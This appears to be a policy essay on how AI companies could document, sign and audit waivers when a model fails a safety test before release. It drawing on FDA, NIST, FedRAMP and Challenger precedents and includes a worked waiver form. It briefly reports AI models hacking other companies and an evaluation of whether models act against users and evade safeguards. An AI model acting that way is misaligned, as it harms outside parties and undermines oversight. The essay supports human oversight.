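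Fear of legal liability discourages companies from waiving failed tests, because they expect to pay for more of the harm they cause. In August 2026, 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law when its models hacked other companies, and told it to keep its records of the incidents. Customers and investors can punish carelessness too, as Sarepta's falling sales and market value suggest. But customers also punish delay, as some of OpenAI's customers threatened to do when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

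These pressures also differ in timing. Carpenter and colleagues point out that the FDA faced a quick and certain penalty for missing a deadline, while the damage from a poor decision was uncertain and might take years to appear. An AI executive deciding whether to delay a launch faces the same imbalance.

Rules that apply to every company would reduce the disadvantage of waiting. The Inquirer reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to find a way to slow AI development if it becomes too fast, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

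annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on LessWrong, suggests a more specific rule. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a powerful model with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using that version internally for anything except safety tests. The wait would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, and a public body would then confirm or revoke the decision.

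The FDA's deadlines set the latest date for a decision, whereas this rule would set the earliest. Staff would gain nothing by hurrying the tests, because finishing early would not bring the model into use sooner. But a company could still do very little testing while it waited, or restrict what outsiders could examine. In December 2026, Apollo Research said that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's access during a four-month pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo was investigating whether OpenAI's models might act against users and whether safeguards would catch them. With narrower access, it may not be able to tell even after four months.

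## What should a waiver contain, and who should sign it?

Before it is under pressure to meet a launch date, a company needs to decide who can waive a failed test. Some researchers think nobody should be able to waive one for the most serious AI risks.

### Should anyone be able to waive an AI gate?

Campos and colleagues want thresholds that automatically require a company to pause development if its controls fall short. The company would do most of the work before the final training run, including choosing its risk tolerance, thresholds and safeguards. That would give it time to build the safeguards, and nobody would be tempted to weaken them because a launch was close. Ideally a regulator would set the tolerable risk, as in US aviation, where failures that prevent a safe landing may occur at most once per billion flight hours.

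Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also want limits fixed in advance, because companies will otherwise find reasons to accept whatever risk they discover. But they think a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, should only inform decisions for now. Estimates of AI risk are too unreliable, since there are few past incidents and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about attackers. They would rely mainly on capability thresholds, because tests can measure capabilities better than risk, but they accept that even these might only inform decisions.

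The two sides differ mostly over how far to trust risk estimates. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, an automatic rule will stop some safe models and pass some dangerous ones. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking a test score to a yearly risk is still hard. But an executive with discretion has the same poor estimate and is also under pressure to meet a launch date. Koessler and colleagues suggest a compromise: crossing a threshold would trigger extra tests or a notice to the board or a regulator, who might have a veto.

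A strict rule can also encourage people to evade it. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may produce artificially low risk estimates. Schuett (2023) similarly argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that a pause under a safety framework costs so much that staff have strong incentives to conclude that their safeguards are adequate. Karnofsky described this kind of pressure at Anthropic. If a company has no legitimate way to launch after a failed test, people who want to launch will argue about the score instead. With a waiver, the failing score stays on file and a named person is accountable for the decision. But people will use waivers if they are available, as Mulloy did six times before Challenger.

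It is probably best to have both kinds of gate. Koessler and colleagues describe industries that set two limits. A company may not proceed above the higher limit, but may proceed between the two if it takes specified measures. US defence contractors seeking security certification face similar rules. According to Ancitus' *Plan of Action & Milestones*, they can postpone only the lowest-weighted requirements, with one narrow exception, and they lose the certification if any remain unmet after 180 days.

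An AI company could likewise forbid waivers where a failure might kill thousands of people, and allow them for less dangerous failures on noisy tests. The invented company's test could be waived under this rule if the 14 answers involve nothing worse than fraud, because a model within the limit can fail it by chance. A company would still be tempted to evade the hard gates, where waivers are forbidden, so someone outside the company should judge whether a model has reached them.

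### Federal security approvals as a model

US federal agencies already use a suitable form, the authorisation to operate, which the head of CMS signed for HealthCare.gov. NIST's 2018 *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* describes the procedure. Assessors test the system's protections and report any weaknesses. The system's owner then writes a "plan of action and milestones", which lists the repairs, the resources they need and their completion dates. A senior official reads the report and the plan, then signs the authorisation or refuses it.

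Several of NIST's rules would suit AI releases. The authorising official cannot delegate the acceptance of risk, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can pass release decisions to a designee. The approval includes its conditions and usually an end date. After a repair, assessors retest and add the new result without changing the original. An official who takes over the job must review the approval and then sign for the risk personally, impose new conditions or reopen the decision.

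The US Internal Revenue Service's *Authorization to Operate / Attestation of Security Assessment* is a template for a short approval memo. The official and the system's owner both sign it, the official promises progress reports at least quarterly, and the approval lasts three years.

An AI company would need to change a few things. NIST doesn't require a repair plan for a weakness that the official simply accepts, so the weakness could stay open indefinitely. The IRS template has no space to record disagreement. Three years is far too long for AI, since a company may release several generations of models in that time.

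### Who signs, and on what terms

More dangerous failures should go to more senior people, as they do under the US military's MIL-STD-882E. The invented company could use three levels.

| Worst plausible result of a harmful answer | Who can sign a waiver |
|---|---|
| Offence or a small financial loss | An executive senior to the person who asks |
| Serious loss or injury to individuals | The chief executive, if the board's safety committee agrees |
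| Deaths on a large scale | Nobody |

The safety group should choose the level, because a product manager who chose it could also choose who signs.

The person who signs a waiver should not be responsible for meeting the launch date. Under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, a cloud company can't excuse its own failures. The *Continuous Monitoring Playbook* gives the power to approve deviations to an official at the agency that uses the service. Chief executives of AI companies are never completely free of launch pressure, since they answer to investors. A company can at least make the head of product responsible for the date, avoid tying the chief executive's bonus to it, and require a second signature.

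The second person must be someone the chief executive can't dismiss, such as an independent director. NIST's rules for joint authorisations include the useful condition that an approval lasts only while all the signatories agree, so any of them can end it later. For an especially sensitive case, a company could also ask an outsider for approval. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests that before a company uses a model that could greatly speed up AI research, even internally, a governance board and a third party should both approve the argument that the model is safe.

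Anyone who disagrees with the waiver should write the objection in their own words, and the signatory should reply in writing. If there are no objections, each member of the safety group should confirm they have none. Otherwise silence looks like agreement, as it did in the teleconference before Challenger's launch.

A compensating control needs its own test, because phrases like "extra monitoring" can describe almost anything. It should also reduce the risk the company is accepting. HealthCare.gov's extra monitoring, for example, did little for the site's first users.

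The waiver should expire soon. Older guidance from FedRAMP gave cloud companies 30 days to fix critical and high-risk weaknesses and 90 days to fix moderate ones. If a company was waiting for a supplier to fix a high-risk weakness, it had 30 days to reduce the risk to moderate by other means. An AI company could allow one renewal, after which the model must pass or be withdrawn. Without a cap, repeated waivers can make 14 the new limit without anyone deciding to change it.

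The company should regularly tell the board how many tests it ran, how many waivers staff requested and how many executives granted. Directors who see only one reasonable waiver form at a time won't notice if executives grant every request in a year.

Directors and any regulator should receive each waiver immediately. The company could publish it when it expires, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Delaying publication is reasonable if the waiver describes a trick that still works on the model, but the company should announce at once that the waiver exists.

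### A completed waiver

Suppose the invented company can't finish a fix before its launch, so it decides to launch only to the 200 vetted businesses. It still needs a waiver, because its rule covers every release.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 4.2 only, digital fingerprint attached |
| Requirement | The model complies with at most 10 of 1,000 harmful requests |
| Result | 14 of 1,000 (1.4%) on 23 February, the only run. 95% confidence interval: 0.8% to 2.3% |
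| Cause | Nine requests disguised scam messages as dialogue for a story. Cause of the other five unknown. All 14 concerned fraud |
| Who is exposed | Members of the public whom a customer's staff might defraud. They have not agreed to this risk |
| Substitute control | Access for 200 vetted businesses only. A monitor checks every answer and suspends accounts that receive harmful ones |
| Measured effect | Testers planted 300 harmful answers in trial traffic, and the monitor caught 276 (92%, interval 88% to 95%) |
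| Reason not to wait | The fix needs five weeks, and customers' contracts start on 1 March |
| Recommendation | Safety group, 4 to 1: launch on these terms |
| Dissent | L. Osei, safety group: "The monitor acts after the customer has read the answer. We should wait." Memo and reply attached |
| Repair plan | T. Bierman, head of product, will have the model retrained by 31 March and tested once on 1,000 new requests by 9 April |
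| Risk accepted by | R. Haugen, chief executive, 26 February |
| Agreed by | P. Whitlock, independent director and chair of the board's safety committee, 26 February |
| Expiry | 30 April, with at most one renewal of 30 days |
| Revoked if | Staff confirm 15 harmful answers in a calendar month, or one that helps with a weapon, or either signatory withdraws |

An attachment should show how the company calculated the remaining risk. Suppose it expects the 200 businesses to send 2 million requests a month, of which 3 in 10,000, or 600, are harmful. If the model complies with 1.4% of those, it would answer about 8, and the monitor would miss fewer than one of those answers.

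A public launch might bring 500 million requests a month. If the same share were harmful, a model that barely met the 1% limit would answer 1,500 harmful requests. The restricted launch of a model that failed would therefore produce far fewer harmful answers than a public launch of one that passed, which is a good argument that the restriction protects the public at least as well as four more refusals would. The argument still depends on the company's guess about how many requests will be harmful, and one convincing scam message can reach thousands of victims.

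The company can also check whether its limit for revoking the waiver is sensible. If the estimates are right, staff should confirm about 7.7 harmful answers a month, and would reach the limit of 15 by chance in about 1.3% of months. If the model's true compliance rate were twice as high, they would reach 15 in about 58% of months. The limit would therefore rarely cause a false alarm, but a serious problem could easily stay below it in the first month, which is another reason for the waiver to expire after two months.

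### The same form, filled in badly

An executive in a hurry might write this instead.

| Field | Entry | What nobody can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The model should robustly refuse harmful requests | Whether it failed |
| Result | Slightly outside the target range | By how much, and after how many runs |
| Cause | Known edge cases | Whether a later fix dealt with them |
| Who is exposed | A limited set of users | How many users, and whether others could be harmed |
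| Substitute control | Enhanced monitoring | Whether it existed on launch day, or worked |
| Recommendation | Safety group consulted | What the group advised |
| Dissent | Concerns raised and addressed | Who objected, and whether they were satisfied |
| Risk accepted by | Leadership | Whom to ask |
| Expiry | When resolved | Whether it has expired |
| Revoked if | Risk becomes unacceptable | Whether that has happened |

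A waiver could be accurate in every entry and still be useless, because almost nothing that happened after the launch could prove it wrong. If customers received 40 harmful answers in March, a waiver that set a lower limit would require the company to withdraw the model, while one without a limit would let the executives meet and decide that 40 was acceptable.

The vague form might also look more professional to a busy director, because the good one records that the company doesn't know what caused five failures and that a colleague wanted to wait.

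### Who looks for missing waivers?

A well-designed waiver form doesn't help if a company launches without filling it in. Many large companies have an internal audit team, which checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board instead of the executives. Schuett proposed that leading AI developers create such teams, and found no sign that any of them had one. An auditor could attend meetings, interview staff and tell directors how far to trust what executives report. The team could also take complaints from employees who are afraid to go to their managers.

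Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest that auditors compare each release with the company's numerical limits and look for exceptions. Auditors would also read the unredacted minutes of board meetings to find launches that went ahead despite unresolved objections. They would look for cases in which the safety framework had stopped or changed a decision, since a framework that never does either may exist only for appearances. They would also confirm that the company released the same model it had tested.

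Gomez and colleagues would have auditors carry out a quick review if a launch lacked the required signatures. Such a review typically takes six to eight weeks, about as long as the invented waiver lasts, so one that began at launch would finish just in time to inform a decision about renewal.

Paperwork alone can mislead auditors. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident-handling procedures but had not fixed known weaknesses before its 2017 data breach. Auditors of the invented company should therefore plant some harmful answers and see whether the monitor catches them.

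Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Insiders can handle the most sensitive material, and outsiders add expertise and credibility. But Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and that few people understand both auditing and AI. An audit team is therefore useful alongside outside review but a poor replacement for it.

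### What waivers cost

Federal agencies' experience is also a warning about paperwork. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief on federal cybersecurity, reports that people describe the authorisation process as slow, duplicative and ineffective. In late 2025 the Pentagon announced a replacement for its version of the framework. *The Pentagon's Shift to Continuous, Automated Cyber Risk Management* (Sivesind, 2025) reports that security professionals had long criticised the old version's static checklists, and that the new system relies on continuous, automated checks.

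Software can fill in the test results, dates and model version, which would save AI companies some of this work. People would still have to write the cause of the failure, the reason not to wait and any dissent. One page per waiver is a small burden for a company that releases a few major models a year, but it would be a large one if the company used the same form for every minor update.

Legal exposure is harder to deal with. If a customer of the invented company defrauds someone, the victim's lawyer will want the page where the chief executive accepted that risk. The company's lawyers may therefore push for the vague version. Schuett expects managers to resist auditors if they could be personally liable for mistakes the auditors find.

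But vagueness doesn't reliably protect them. British regulators fined TSB's former chief information officer even though there was no signed waiver for the missing test. A regulator could encourage candour by treating an honest, complete waiver as a reason for a lower penalty and a missing one as a reason for a higher one. That would not stop private lawsuits, and good documentation shouldn't excuse a reckless decision.

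Signing can also become routine, as dismissing alerts has for doctors. Making the signatory write the reason may help, as it seems to have done in the Shanghai hospital, but people can learn to copy reasons too. Auditors could take a sample of old requests, hide the decisions, and ask an experienced outsider which ones to approve. If the outsider would have refused a third and the chief executive refused none, the board should find out why.
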